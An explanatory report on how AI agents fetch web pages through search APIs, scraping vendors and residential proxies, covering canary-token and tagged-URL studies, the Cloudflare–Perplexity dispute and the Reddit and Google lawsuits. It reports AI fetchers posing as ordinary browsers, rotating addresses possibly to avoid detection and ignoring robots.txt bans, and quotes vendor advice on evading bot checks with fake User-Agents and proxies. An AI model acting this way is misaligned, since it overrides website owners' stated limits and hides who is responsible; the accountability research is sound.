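# Scraping Vendors, Residential Proxies and Accountability for AI Agents' Web Access

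## How an agent's request reaches a website through other companies and private homes

AI agents are AI systems that search, open and act on web pages to carry out a user's request. Chatbots with web search are the most familiar kind. The company that builds an agent may buy search results from one firm and page text from another instead of collecting the pages itself. The second firm may send its requests through the phones, televisions and computers of households that have no dealings with the agent or its user. A relay that passes a customer's web traffic through a home internet connection is called a residential proxy.

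Each company or device between an agent and a website makes it harder for the website to learn who wanted its page, and for a household whose connection was used to learn whose traffic it carried. Provenance is the record of who requested a page, for whom, and through which companies and devices. An accountability gap exists when a request does harm and nobody can identify a party on the path or hold one responsible. Agents' traffic is growing fast. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, showing that page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold over 2025. It is harder to measure how much of agents' traffic passes through homes.

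### From the question to the scraping vendor

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, in Leeds, needs a new drain pump for her dishwasher. She gives an agent the model number and asks which British shop has the part in stock today, and at what price. The agent's developer receives her question, the account it came from and the time, and can store all of it. Ruth gets an answer and perhaps a link, but nothing on her screen shows how the developer obtained the pages used to produce the answer.

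*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to get web pages for an AI agent. The developer can use an index of stored pages, either its own or that of a search company such as Google, Bing or Brave. Or a fetcher, a program that requests a web page on the agent's behalf, can get the page live while the user waits. Using a stored page leaves no trace at the website when the user asks a question, because the page was collected earlier and not for any particular user. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also keep pages fetched live for one user and answer other users from the copy, so a single line in a website's log can represent many people's questions.

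Ruth wants today's stock, so her agent runs a live search. It reduces her question to a few search words and sends them to a search-results API, a paid service that returns a search engine's results to software. Some of these services hold a licence from the search engine, while others scrape it, meaning they collect its results automatically. Both kinds are cheap. *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (2026) lists Google's own service at $5 per thousand queries beyond a free hundred a day, and SerpApi, an outside supplier, at $25 to $275 a month for 1,000 to 30,000 searches. The API company can record the developer's account, the search words and the time. It cannot identify Ruth unless the developer chooses to pass on information about her, and it cannot see what happens to the results.

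The results include a small parts shop in Norwich. The developer could send its own fetcher there, but in this case it has a contract with a scraping vendor, a company that collects web pages automatically and sells them, or sells the means to collect them. The developer sends the vendor the address of the shop's product page. The vendor loads the page, perhaps in a hosted browser (one that runs on the vendor's machines and takes its instructions from the agent), and returns the text. The vendor's records can show which customer ordered which page and when, but not why. The vendor receives only a web address, in a queue with thousands of others, so neither it nor anyone who handles the request afterwards can know that Ruth exists or what she asked.

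One company sometimes fills several of these roles. Oxylabs' sales page *Buy Fast Residential Proxies* lists a search service, a scraping service, a browser for agents and residential proxies in a single menu. If a developer buys everything from one such seller, that company holds most of the records of the agent's requests. Buying from four sellers splits those records among them, and each seller decides how long to keep its own.

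### Through a gateway and a stranger's television

Every request to a website carries an IP address, a numeric label for the connection it came from. The vendor's first attempt comes from a data centre, and the shop's website blocks it. The vendor then tries again through a proxy company.

The scraping vendor's software never contacts a home directly. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The vendor sends its request to a gateway, a server that the proxy company runs. The gateway forwards the request to a household device, which contacts the website, and the reply travels back the same way. The vendor may ask for a country or a city, but the gateway chooses the device, so a vendor that asks for a British home does not ordinarily know whose home it got. The proxy company can record the vendor's account, the payment, the name of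 the website, the device and the time, so it can match the vendor with a particular home. It does not usually see the page itself, because most websites encrypt their traffic and the gateway only passes the encrypted data along.

Sometimes even the proxy company cannot make that match. In *Resident Evil*, the first study of the trade, Mi, Feng and colleagues bought access to five proxy services in 2017 and sent 62 million labelled requests through them to their own servers. They found a second set of gateways, hidden from customers, between the gateways customers use and the homes. They also found that requests they had paid IAPS Security to carry were leaving through devices that ran the software of another provider, Luminati, and concluded that IAPS was very likely a reseller. Luminati checked its customers' backgrounds, but IAPS did not, and it took payment in bitcoin. In such a case,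 an investigator could use Luminati's records to identify IAPS, but might find only a bitcoin payment in the records at IAPS.

This part of the route is still poorly understood. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), calls the operators that steer traffic to the devices "wranglers" and lists their dealings with the companies that sell proxy access among the questions still unanswered.

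For Ruth's page, the gateway picks a television in Swansea. Its owner, Colin, installed a free puzzle game on it last year. The game's maker built in a proxy SDK, a software component that turns the user's device into an exit node. An exit node is the household device from which relayed traffic reaches the website.

Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (2026) shows what such a component does. The security firm and an outside researcher took apart the SDK of Bright Data, which markets its household network as the world's largest, and recorded 30 days of its traffic. They studied the version for Apple's mobile devices, so the television version may differ in detail. When the app starts, the SDK fetches its settings and opens a lasting connection to a Bright Data server. The server returns the device's public address, assigns it a session identifier and polls it for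 its condition. The device continually reports its battery level, network type, processor load, and whether the screen is on or a call is in progress. As long as these readings stay within set limits, the server can send jobs, and the SDK requests the pages over the home connection. The settings treat a device as idle even while its owner is reading the screen or talking on the phone.

So the proxy company gets continuous readings from Colin's television in exchange for a puzzle game. Hardly anyone records the data leaving their television, but if Colin recorded all of it, he could sort it into connections with the gateway, status messages to the proxy company, and relayed connections to websites, as Huang and colleagues did with traffic from exit nodes they ran themselves. The relayed connections would show him the parts shop's name and the time, but nothing about the vendor, the developer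 or Ruth.

At the far end, the shop's server logs a Swansea address, the page, the time and a User-Agent, the name a program sends when it requests a page. A program can send any name. Chen and colleagues tested AI services by asking them about pages on websites the researchers controlled. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers sent their own names and came from one or two cloud networks each. xAI's requests carried the name of a desktop browser and came from about 1,260 networks, with a new address almost every time. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 62 came from internet or phone providers and 38 from hosting companies. Relaying requests through homes would produce that pattern, but many telecom companies also rent out servers, so the logs are not proof that any household device took part.

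A generic browser name also weakens robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator sets out which automated visitors may read which pages, because the rules identify visitors by the names they give. Compliance with the file, which Seiden and colleagues call a "polite request", is voluntary anyway.

The shop can still look up the network behind an address. A network here is a block of internet addresses that one organisation runs, identified by an autonomous system number (ASN). The lookup identifies only the organisation. Layer3 Intel's *Residential Proxies Detected on White House Network* (November 2026) reported proxy traffic leaving AS2650, a network registered to the Executive Office of the President, 236 times in 30 days and through 28 proxy services. That is good evidence of where the traffic came out, but no evidence that anyone in the White House wanted those pages. Similarly,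 a request from Colin's flat is no evidence that anyone there wanted the page.

### Why websites treat household addresses differently

*Explaining residential proxy* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the marketing trade, describes an IP address as a crude signal of trust. The address ranges of data centres are public and easy to classify. Few shoppers browse from a data centre, so a shop loses few customers if it blocks those ranges or makes visitors from them solve a puzzle to show they are human. *Residential Proxies*, by the security company Spur, attributes the demand for relays through household connections to how easily websites can identify and block data-centre addresses.

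Websites' customers also use household addresses. Internet providers reassign these addresses regularly, and one or more households may share one. Mi and colleagues found that 90% of the addresses they followed relayed traffic for less than 870 seconds (14.5 minutes), and that only 2.2% of all those they collected had ever appeared on a blacklist. By the time a website decides that an address is suspect, the relaying has probably moved elsewhere. IST adds that devices in these networks also carry their owners' ordinary browsing, so blocking household addresses will almost certainly affect real users. If the Norwich shop blocks Colin's address, it also blocks Colin, who might want to buy a pump, or whoever the provider gives the address to next.

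Customers are therefore paying for the address. Huang and colleagues first tried to run exit nodes for their study on rented cloud machines, but all three proxy providers rejected the machines because they did not have home or mobile addresses. Rijo cites an August 2026 survey of ten providers, with advertised prices between $0.49 and $4.90 per gigabyte of traffic. Some of the business comes from monitoring prices and checking online advertisements, some from fraud, and a good deal from scraping. Include Security and IST both connect the recent growth to AI. They say that publishers put up barriers against scraping, and scrapers turned to addresses that the barriers let through. This explanation is plausible, but neither source quantifies AI's share.

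### How homes come to carry strangers' traffic

Proxy companies recruit exit nodes in three ways. The first is through bandwidth-sharing apps, which pay or reward people for letting others' traffic pass through their connection. Huang and colleagues tested three of these apps, PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain, and confirmed that the shared bandwidth served residential proxy traffic and nothing else. The second is through a proxy SDK inside an unrelated app, like Colin's game. Clark, Guan and Liao (2026) write in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* that such software often reaches phones without meaningful consent. The third is through malicious software, which criminals secretly install on a device or which comes preinstalled. Whittaker (2026) gives knock-off digital picture frames and Android streaming boxes as typical carriers in *How residential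 proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*.

Specialists disagree about how many devices in residential proxy networks are hijacked. IST holds that very few carry malware and that most run seemingly normal software. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* describes a massive, hidden part of the supply that depends on hijacked devices. Part of the disagreement may be over what to call software that a device's owner never knowingly agreed to. The way a device was recruited also doesn't establish what its owner knew. For *Exit Signs* (2026), van Rijswijk-Deij studied exit software that users had supposedly installed themselves and helped notify 72 educational institutions about it. Replies from 47 showed that some of it had come bundled with other programs or had spread when a browser copied its settings from one computer to another.

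The commercial model dates to 2014 and a free VPN called Hola. A VPN sends a person's traffic through another machine, often to reach websites that are closed to visitors from that person's country. Hola avoided paying for those machines by routing its users' traffic through one another's devices. Luminati, a business under the same parent company, began selling customers the use of these devices as exit nodes, for up to $20 per gigabyte according to Kaspersky's *Misadventures with Hola service, or A lot of strings attached*. Few outsiders knew of the link until May 2015, when a flood of posts crashed the message board 8chan and its founder, Fredrick Brennan, revealed that the posts had come through Luminati. Neither company's website had mentioned the other until that week, Hackett (2015) reported in *You joined a botnet if you use this VPN service*. Hola then added an explanation to its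 FAQ and offered to let users keep their devices out of the arrangement for $5 a month. Its co-founder Ofer Vilenski conceded that not all users understood the arrangement, but said most of them did not care. A London investment fund bought Luminati in 2017, and it now trades as Bright Data.

### The complaint

On the night Ruth asks her question, the Norwich shop's website receives nine thousand page requests in ten minutes, nearly every one from a different home, and stops taking orders. The shop's owner wants to find out who did this and bill them. The line she picks from her log happens to be the request from Colin's television.

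The lookup gives her Colin's internet provider, and she writes to it. The provider can match the address and the minute to Colin's account, if it still has the record, but it is unlikely to give a customer's name to a stranger without a court order. It sends Colin a warning instead, because the abuse is linked to his address. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) explains this risk to householders. Colin scans his laptop and finds nothing, because the laptop isn't the source. If he persists and traces the problem to the game, he can name its maker, and the maker can name the proxy company. The proxy company, if it logged the job, can name the scraping vendor, or a reseller who might. The vendor can name the developer, who can search its records for the shop's product page and find Ruth's request for a pump.

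Ruth did not crash the shop's website. One question can set off several requests (the median for xAI's fetcher in the tests by Chen and colleagues was six), but not nine thousand. The others came from other people's questions, a different customer of the vendor, or a fault in somebody's software. To find out which, the owner would have to trace other lines of her log in the same way. Every step depends on a record that someone else made, kept and is willing to open, so a single deleted log would end the search.

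Brennan's search in 2015 went faster because the attacker told him in a chat about signing up for a free trial with Luminati. Other website owners cannot count on such an admission. Until then, Brennan had assumed that somebody had rented a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He explained in The Register's *'Free' VPN Hola is LITERALLY flogging access to users' devices* (2015) that nothing in the traffic identified its source: "no tell-tale open port, no special header from Luminati, and no specific range". Vilenski confirmed that the attack had used the network and said that the customer had got through the company's screening; the account was soon closed. The proxy company therefore had a record that led to a customer, but until the attacker told him, Brennan had no way to work out which company's records to ask for.

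The Norwich owner's complaint comes apart into four questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. Who asked? Ruth, the developer and the vendor each asked for something, and only their own records connect the three. Signed requests, which would let a fetcher prove its name to a website, could answer part of this.
2. Who carried it? The answer takes in the companies as well as the television. Measurements on the network can find exit nodes, while contracts and court files are better at showing which firm bought from which.
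3. Did the carrier consent? Colin may have pressed a button on his remote control. Whether he knew what the button did depends on the wording on the screen and on what people understand by it, and an owner whose device came infected never had a button to press.
4. Who can be made to answer? A full list of names does not decide this. The owner could trace every link and still find that Ruth did nothing wrong, that Colin had no idea, and that each company in between has a contract that puts the responsibility on its customer.

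## Controlled tests of where AI services get their pages

The Norwich shop's owner has to start from a line in her log and trace it through records that other companies hold. A researcher can instead build a website, put something on it that exists nowhere else, question a chatbot about it, and compare the answer with the site's own log. Two university teams did this in 2026. Seiden and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, marked the text of their pages, which let them tell whose copy of a page a chatbot had read. Chen and colleagues, at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, marked the web addresses, which let them identify the requests that a question had triggered.

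### A different set of facts for every visitor

The Duke team bought 20 .com domains with no recent history and gave each an invented person or company, similar to the surrealist painter and energy drink in their pilot study. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town or the title of a painting, and the server filled them with new values for every new visitor. These planted values, called canary tokens, show which copy of the page was the source if they turn up elsewhere. The server counted each combination of User-Agent and network as one visitor, so a program that came back under the same name from the same network got the same values. For example, if only Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine, gets a page that gives the painter's home town as Larrymouth, then a chatbot that answers "Larrymouth" got it from Google's copy, directly or through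 somebody else.

Seiden and colleagues submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, hid links to them on four other websites, and waited two months. In March and April 2026 they questioned 22 chatbots. They first described the person or company, told the chatbot to search the internet, and asked one question for each blank. In the same chat, they then asked whether it had found any variant websites, hoping to draw out copies that had arrived by another route. Four chatbots (DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid) returned nothing from the sites and often answered that no such person or company existed, leaving 18.

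The team used two counts to link a chatbot to a visitor. *T* is the total number of that visitor's tokens in the chatbot's answers across all sites, and *W* is the number of sites on which any of them appeared. The team declared a match when *T* ≥ 2 and *W* ≥ 1. The condition on *W* is redundant because two tokens must come from at least one site, so any two tokens are enough, whether they come from the same site or different ones.

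Before counting, the team discarded ambiguous tokens. They dropped all numbers, because a chatbot can write "2024" for many reasons. They also dropped tokens that formed part of longer ones ("Port" inside "West Port") and values that the server had accidentally given to two visitors. In the first round, this removed 928 of the 2,325 tokens found, or 40%. Such a large cut could hide real links but not create false ones.

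### How often guessing would produce a match

A chatbot that knows nothing about the painter may still make up a home town, which could happen to match one the server gave to a visitor. Seiden and colleagues put the chance of two such matches at about one in a million for one pair of tokens and one visitor, but each site had hundreds of visitors.

Take a chatbot that guesses all ten answers at random, and assume that every token came from the team's smallest pool, which held 4,761 values. Two particular guesses both match one particular visitor's tokens with probability 1/4,761². Ten tokens make 45 pairs, and the average site had about 592 visitors, so the chance of a false match on one site is at most

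45 × 592 / 4,761² ≈ 0.0012,

or roughly 0.12%.

This covers only matches within a single site, but the rule also counts one token on each of two sites as a match. A crawler that visited all 20 sites received 200 tokens, which make 19,900 pairs. A chatbot that guessed all 200 answers would match that crawler by accident at most 0.09% of the time. The chance of matching at least one of the sites' 4,042 distinct visitors is much higher. These visitors saw about three sites each on average, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 7% to 37% per chatbot, depending on how unevenly the visits were distributed.

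No chatbot in the study is likely to have guessed 200 answers in a row, so the real risk is far below that ceiling. Guesses also aren't random, since a chatbot is more likely to make up "John" than "Larrymouth". Still, the calculation is useful for judging which matches to trust. The link between Anthropic's Claude and Brave's crawler is based on 88 tokens from all 20 sites. Reka, a smaller company's chatbot, matched Google's crawler on three tokens from three sites. That is thin evidence, but guessing would produce it less than once in 80,000 tries. The weakest links are two of those for Solar, a chatbot from the Korean company Upstage. It matched a Safari browser name and a Firefox one on two tokens each, and both tokens in each match came from a single site.

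### Copies that came through a search engine

In the first round, ten of the 18 chatbots returned facts that the server had given only to search-engine crawlers. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot used their owners' crawlers. The other eight relied on another company's crawler. Claude, Venice and Mistral's Vibe returned facts collected by Brave's crawler, while Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen and Reka returned facts collected by Google's. In a later round, StepFun's Step-3 also returned facts collected by Google's crawler.

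A scraper could have posed as Google's crawler to get those pages, so Seiden and colleagues checked which networks the tokens had gone to. Every token tied to Google's crawler had gone to Google's network. Because Brave does not publish its network numbers, the team searched for their sites on Brave Search and found that the snippets contained tokens sent to the same network. The crawlers were genuine, and the chatbots received copies that the search engines had already made.

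The test cannot show whether the chatbot got the text from a licensed search-results API or from one that scrapes Google, because the words and tokens are the same either way. Better tokens would not help, because a website can vary what it gives to Google's crawler but cannot control what Google then gives to each of its customers.

Public documentation fills the gap for some pairs. Anthropic's use of Brave was already known, but the team found no public record of Perplexity or Qwen using Google's results. The lack of a record is weak evidence of scraping, since companies may keep a licence confidential. Either way, if the owner of the Norwich shop blocks every AI fetcher she can name, her page can still reach Perplexity's users through Google. She can prevent this only by leaving Google's index, where most of her customers find her.

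Six chatbots (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) also returned facts that the server had given to visitors with ordinary browser names. Answers from Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched 21 browser strings, including those of WeChat's built-in browser and the note-taking program Obsidian. Each string matched on only one site, with four to nine tokens. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi's fetcher rotates through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection. A scraping vendor rotating the names for Moonshot would leave the same tokens. The paper names the networks behind the search crawlers but not those behind the browser names, so this part of the test provides little evidence about whether any of the traffic passed through home internet connections.

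### What happens after the owner closes the door

After the first round, the team took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots. They questioned the chatbots one and two weeks later, then restored all the sites and asked again. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content both from the offline sites and from the sites that disallowed bots.

The two measures differ in a way that is visible in the token counts but not in the number of chatbots. Before the change, the answers contained 1,397 usable tokens across all 20 sites, or about 700 for every ten sites.

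| Usable tokens in all chatbots' answers | After one week | After two weeks | One week after restoring | Two weeks after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites taken offline | 461 | 280 | 618 | 707 |
| Ten sites with a robots.txt ban | 739 | 652 | 793 | 790 |

Taking a site down cut what the chatbots returned by more than half within two weeks, while the ban in robots.txt made hardly any difference. The comparison with 700 is rough because the two groups contained different sites, but that can't explain such a wide gap between the rows.

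These results don't prove that anyone disobeyed the file, because it governs visits, not copies that a program already holds. A site that had carried the ban from its first day would have been a fairer test of obedience, but the team did not try one. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai was the only chatbot that had used the sites, stopped under both conditions and started again afterwards, so a service can take such signals into account if its developer chooses. Baidu's ERNIE seems to have had a second copy to fall back on. While the sites were up, it answered from a copy fetched by a visitor that identified itself as a browser, and once they were down, it answered from the copy fetched by Baidu's search crawler. However, the team may simply have failed to get ERNIE to reveal the crawler's copy earlier.

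### An address that only one service knows

Chen and colleagues wanted to see the live requests but could not trust the browser names or IP addresses they carried. So they added a tag to the end of each web address and gave each tagged address to only one AI service, with a question about the page. A request for an address with xAI's tag must have resulted from the question to xAI, whatever browser name or IP address it carries. The tag stays in the web address through any number of intermediaries, because a scraping vendor needs that address to collect the page. The pages also contained secret codes, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page rather than guessed.

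The team ran these tests between September and November 2026 through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It used two of its own websites, one behind Cloudflare and one connected directly, in case Cloudflare altered the traffic. The fetchers' names and request counts matched on both sites.

| Service | Name its fetcher sent | Median requests per question | Source addresses | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
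| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | 235 | 1 (Microsoft) |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | 47 | 2 (Google and Amazon) |
| xAI | Safari or Chrome on a Mac | 6 | 7,774 | about 1,260 |

The names differ from those in the Duke results, where ChatGPT's answers came from OpenAI's search crawler and Claude's from Brave's. This is probably because the Duke team asked about a person or a company and let the chatbot search, while the KAUST team gave the service an address to fetch. The same service can therefore use a stored index for one question and a live fetcher for the next. Ruth asked about a pump, not a specific page, so her question resembles the Duke test at first and the KAUST test once her agent has picked out the Norwich shop.

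Both teams saw Grok identify itself as Chrome and Safari on a Mac. They used different methods and ran their tests months apart, so Grok's use of browser names is well established.

A middleman can easily change who fetches a page. Chen and colleagues sent many of their questions through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models. Anthropic's own fetcher made the request for one Anthropic model, but OpenRouter's made it for a smaller one. A website owner who sees OpenRouter's name in her log can't tell from it which company's model was being used, and a developer who changes models may change fetchers without noticing.

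### Whose connections xAI's requests used

The 8,286 requests the team recorded from xAI's fetcher came from 7,774 addresses. Only about one request in sixteen reused an address, a pattern that a company with a fixed set of servers does not produce.

To find out what kind of networks these were, Chen and colleagues first used a public database that sorts networks by their owners' business. It put 82% of the requests under internet service providers and 7% under hosting. The database's categories are coarse. It lists Microsoft's network under software and Google's under search, although both companies rent out servers. The team therefore also checked 100 random requests by hand. They traced 62 to internet or phone providers, which implies a true share of about 52% to 71%, at 95% confidence.

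That is most of the traffic, but well below the database's 82%, and even the hand count may overstate how much came from homes. Twelve of the 62 came from a single backbone carrier, a company that mainly connects other networks. Telecom companies also rent out servers themselves, and a proxy seller can lease addresses from an internet provider and use them on machines in a data centre. About half of the providers were in South America, although the questions came from a server in Saudi Arabia.

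The pattern still fits residential proxies, but it does not prove that any request passed through a home or show who supplied the addresses. xAI might run the system itself, buy from a proxy company, or hire a scraping vendor that buys from one. Comparing the 7,774 addresses with lists of known exit nodes from the same days would be a more direct check. A match would show that a proxy network had used the address, but it would not identify xAI's supplier.

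xAI's fetcher usually sent six requests, which overlapped in time. The number rose to as many as 28 when the team's server cut its reply short, and to between 57 and 77 when the server sent the fetcher through an endless chain of redirects. Almost every request came from a new address, so a shop's log could show one person's question as visits from half a dozen households. A server can use a Retry-After header to ask a program to wait before trying again. The team asked for ten seconds, but none of the three services' fetchers waited that long and then retried.

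All three services also share stored copies of pages between users, which distorts the log in the opposite direction by hiding some questions from it. Chen and colleagues showed this by having one account ask about a code on a page and a second account ask about a different code on the same page. The second account got the right code without a new request to the website, so the services had kept the page and not just the earlier answer. OpenAI's copies lasted about half an hour, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. The shop's log therefore overcounts some questions and misses others, and the owner cannot tell which from the log alone.

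### Who reads robots.txt

Both of the KAUST team's websites had a robots.txt file, and the log recorded which fetchers requested it. Anthropic's fetcher had requested the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. It fetched a new copy after 60 to 70 minutes, so a rule that an owner adds might take effect within about an hour. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file in these tests.

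Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. The inference is good for OpenAI, because a fetcher cannot follow rules it has not read unless another of the company's programs passes them on. The evidence against xAI is weaker, because the team could not tag the address of robots.txt, which a fetcher requests on its own, and a request under a browser's name could have come from anyone. Both robots.txt files allowed everything, so the tests show which companies check the rules but not whether Anthropic obeys them.

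OpenAI appears to have changed how it treats robots.txt. When Cloudflare's staff tested ChatGPT in August 2025, its fetcher read the file and stopped when it found a ban. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI rewrote its instructions to website owners. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* (2025) reports that the old wording applied robots.txt to all three of OpenAI's programs, while the new wording left out ChatGPT-User. OpenAI's current page says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users start its visits. The KAUST result from late 2026 is to be expected after such a change, though KAUST tested OpenAI's API and Cloudflare tested ChatGPT itself.

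Field data from the months between support the same conclusion. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, tracked visits to disallowed pages in the first half of 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (2026), ChatGPT-User reached such pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name. Two other fetchers, Bytespider and Youbot, did so at similar rates, but on fewer sites. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy. Its figures cover only fetchers it could identify, so they may miss programs that pass as browsers and make identifiable fetchers look worse by comparison.

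AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to visits that a user starts. Perplexity's position is close to OpenAI's, while Anthropic states that all three of its programs respect the file. The standard sets rules for crawlers and does not mention user-started visits. Ruth could open the shop's page in her own browser, and nobody would expect the browser to consult robots.txt, so arguably it shouldn't matter if she sends an agent instead. But this comparison depends on the page going to the person who asked for it. A service that keeps the page and uses it to answer strangers for the next half hour, or the next day, is doing some of what a search engine does, and robots.txt was written for search engines.

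### Cloudflare, Perplexity and a rented browser

The best-known dispute over such a test began in August 2025. Cloudflare customers who had barred Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules had complained that Perplexity still had their content. According to *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), Cloudflare's staff then bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all automated visitors, blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Corral and colleagues reported that Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

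Cloudflare reported that after Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, the logs showed requests identified as coming from Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and both the addresses and the networks changed. Cloudflare then used network signals and machine learning to fingerprint this visitor and looked for it across all the websites it serves. It counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day on tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the undeclared traffic.

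Perplexity denied it. CyberScoop quoted a spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, who called the post a "sales pitch" and said its screenshots showed no access to content and the bot "isn't even ours". *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* (TechRadar, 2025) reported a longer reply, in which Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests belonged to Browserbase, a company that rents hosted browsers to many customers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Perplexity accounted for at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had counted.

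Cloudflare made one claim about a handful of test sites and another about traffic across its whole network. Perplexity's answer is much stronger against the second claim, because a hosted browser looks the same to a website whichever customer is using it, so a fingerprint of Browserbase's browsers would match everyone who rents them. Corral and colleagues describe the fingerprint in a single sentence, which is too little for an outsider to judge whether it could distinguish between customers.

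Nobody had published the test sites' addresses, and Cloudflare's staff had asked Perplexity about the sites. Unrelated scanners do find new domains, so one visit from a browser identified as Chrome on a Mac would prove little, but Perplexity would need a source for a page's content to answer questions about it accurately. Perplexity's account leaves open whether its own system sent a Browserbase browser to those sites. If it did, the bot was another company's, as Dwyer said, but Perplexity still ordered the visit. Dwyer also said the screenshots showed no access to content. That directly contradicts Cloudflare's account, and neither side's public statements settle the disagreement.

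Cloudflare and Perplexity both had a stake in the dispute. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, and Perplexity, a Cloudflare customer, needed websites to keep letting it in. The later Duke experiment does not settle the dispute. It linked Perplexity to its declared crawler and to Google's, but not to any browser names. However, the Duke team never used a firewall to block crawlers, and Cloudflare says Perplexity disguised its crawler only after being blocked. The allegation has persisted, with publishers making similar complaints about Perplexity in lawsuits.

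Browserbase could have settled the narrower question. A hosted-browser company has to know which account opened each session, at least for billing, and a log of the pages visited from Perplexity's account would show whether they included the test domains. Cloudflare could see the browser and Perplexity could see its own requests, but the record linking the two belonged to Browserbase, which neither company had mentioned before Perplexity gave its explanation.

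## What lawsuits and company statements reveal about buyers and suppliers

A court can order a company like Browserbase to hand over its records, and two American lawsuits over scraped search results have begun to reveal such records. Reddit sued in New York in October 2025, naming the scraping vendors SerpApi and Oxylabs, the proxy seller AWMProxy, and Perplexity as a buyer. Google sued SerpApi in California that December. Neither case has gone to trial, so most of the facts on record are one party's claims about another.

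### Reddit posts, collected from Google

Reddit charges AI companies for bulk access to its users' posts. Google has had a licence since February 2024, and OpenAI has one too. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses the three vendors of getting round Reddit's defences by collecting Google's results pages, which contain excerpts of Reddit posts, instead of scraping Reddit itself. The vendors then allegedly sold those pages.

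In January 2025, Google launched SearchGuard, a system meant to keep automated visitors off its results pages. *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the California court's description of it. When a query arrives from a source Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends JavaScript code that requests specific information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser runs the code and replies without the user noticing, while software that sends queries in bulk usually fails.

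SerpApi has published advice suggesting that customers get past such checks by sending false User-Agent strings, switching IP addresses and using proxies so that their traffic looks like ordinary people's. Its founder, Julien Khaleghy, told a reporter about a tool for "creating fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses".

Reddit also subpoenaed Google and obtained figures for how many search results pages containing Reddit material each vendor collected in the first 13 days of July 2025.

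| Vendor | Results pages with Reddit material | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| SerpApi | 1.84 billion | 142 million |
| Oxylabs | 781 million | 60 million |
| AWMProxy | 482 million | 37 million |

The total is 3.1 billion, slightly more than the "almost three billion" in the text of the complaint. In its own lawsuit, Google estimated that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of artificial queries a day, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. The two figures are compatible because only some results pages contain Reddit posts, but both come from Google, so they aren't independent.

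The figures come with no explanation of how Google assigned disguised queries to three named companies. Google could have refused any query it recognised on arrival, so it presumably sorted them afterwards from patterns in its logs. That method could assign queries to the wrong company where one vendor resells another's IP addresses, as IAPS very likely did with Luminati's. The counts also don't identify the vendors' customers, so they don't show whether Perplexity ordered any of SerpApi's 1.84 billion pages or, if it did, how many.

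To connect Perplexity to the scraping, Reddit wrote a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents. The Duke team's canary tokens later also linked Perplexity to Google's copies of pages. Neither test shows which company carried the text from Google to Perplexity. Reddit doesn't specify this either, alleging that Perplexity "or its agents" worked with "one or more" of the three vendors.

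Reddit sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter in May 2024. Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose fortyfold, and an outside analyst guessed that the two companies had signed a licence. Reddit says they had not. Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has licensed content or contracted with a vendor to scrape it.

### Which customer links are on record

In October 2025, SerpApi's website listed Perplexity, KPMG, Morgan Stanley, Shopify and the United Nations as customers. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) adds Nvidia, Uber and Adobe. A customer list is better evidence than a rival's accusation, but a vendor has a reason to display famous names, and you can't tell from a logo what the customer bought or whether it still buys.

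In its motion to dismiss Reddit's case, Perplexity (2026) acknowledged that SerpApi lists it as a customer but neither confirmed nor denied buying anything from SerpApi. It objected that Reddit had not stated when the two companies made an agreement, what the terms were, or what Perplexity had bought.

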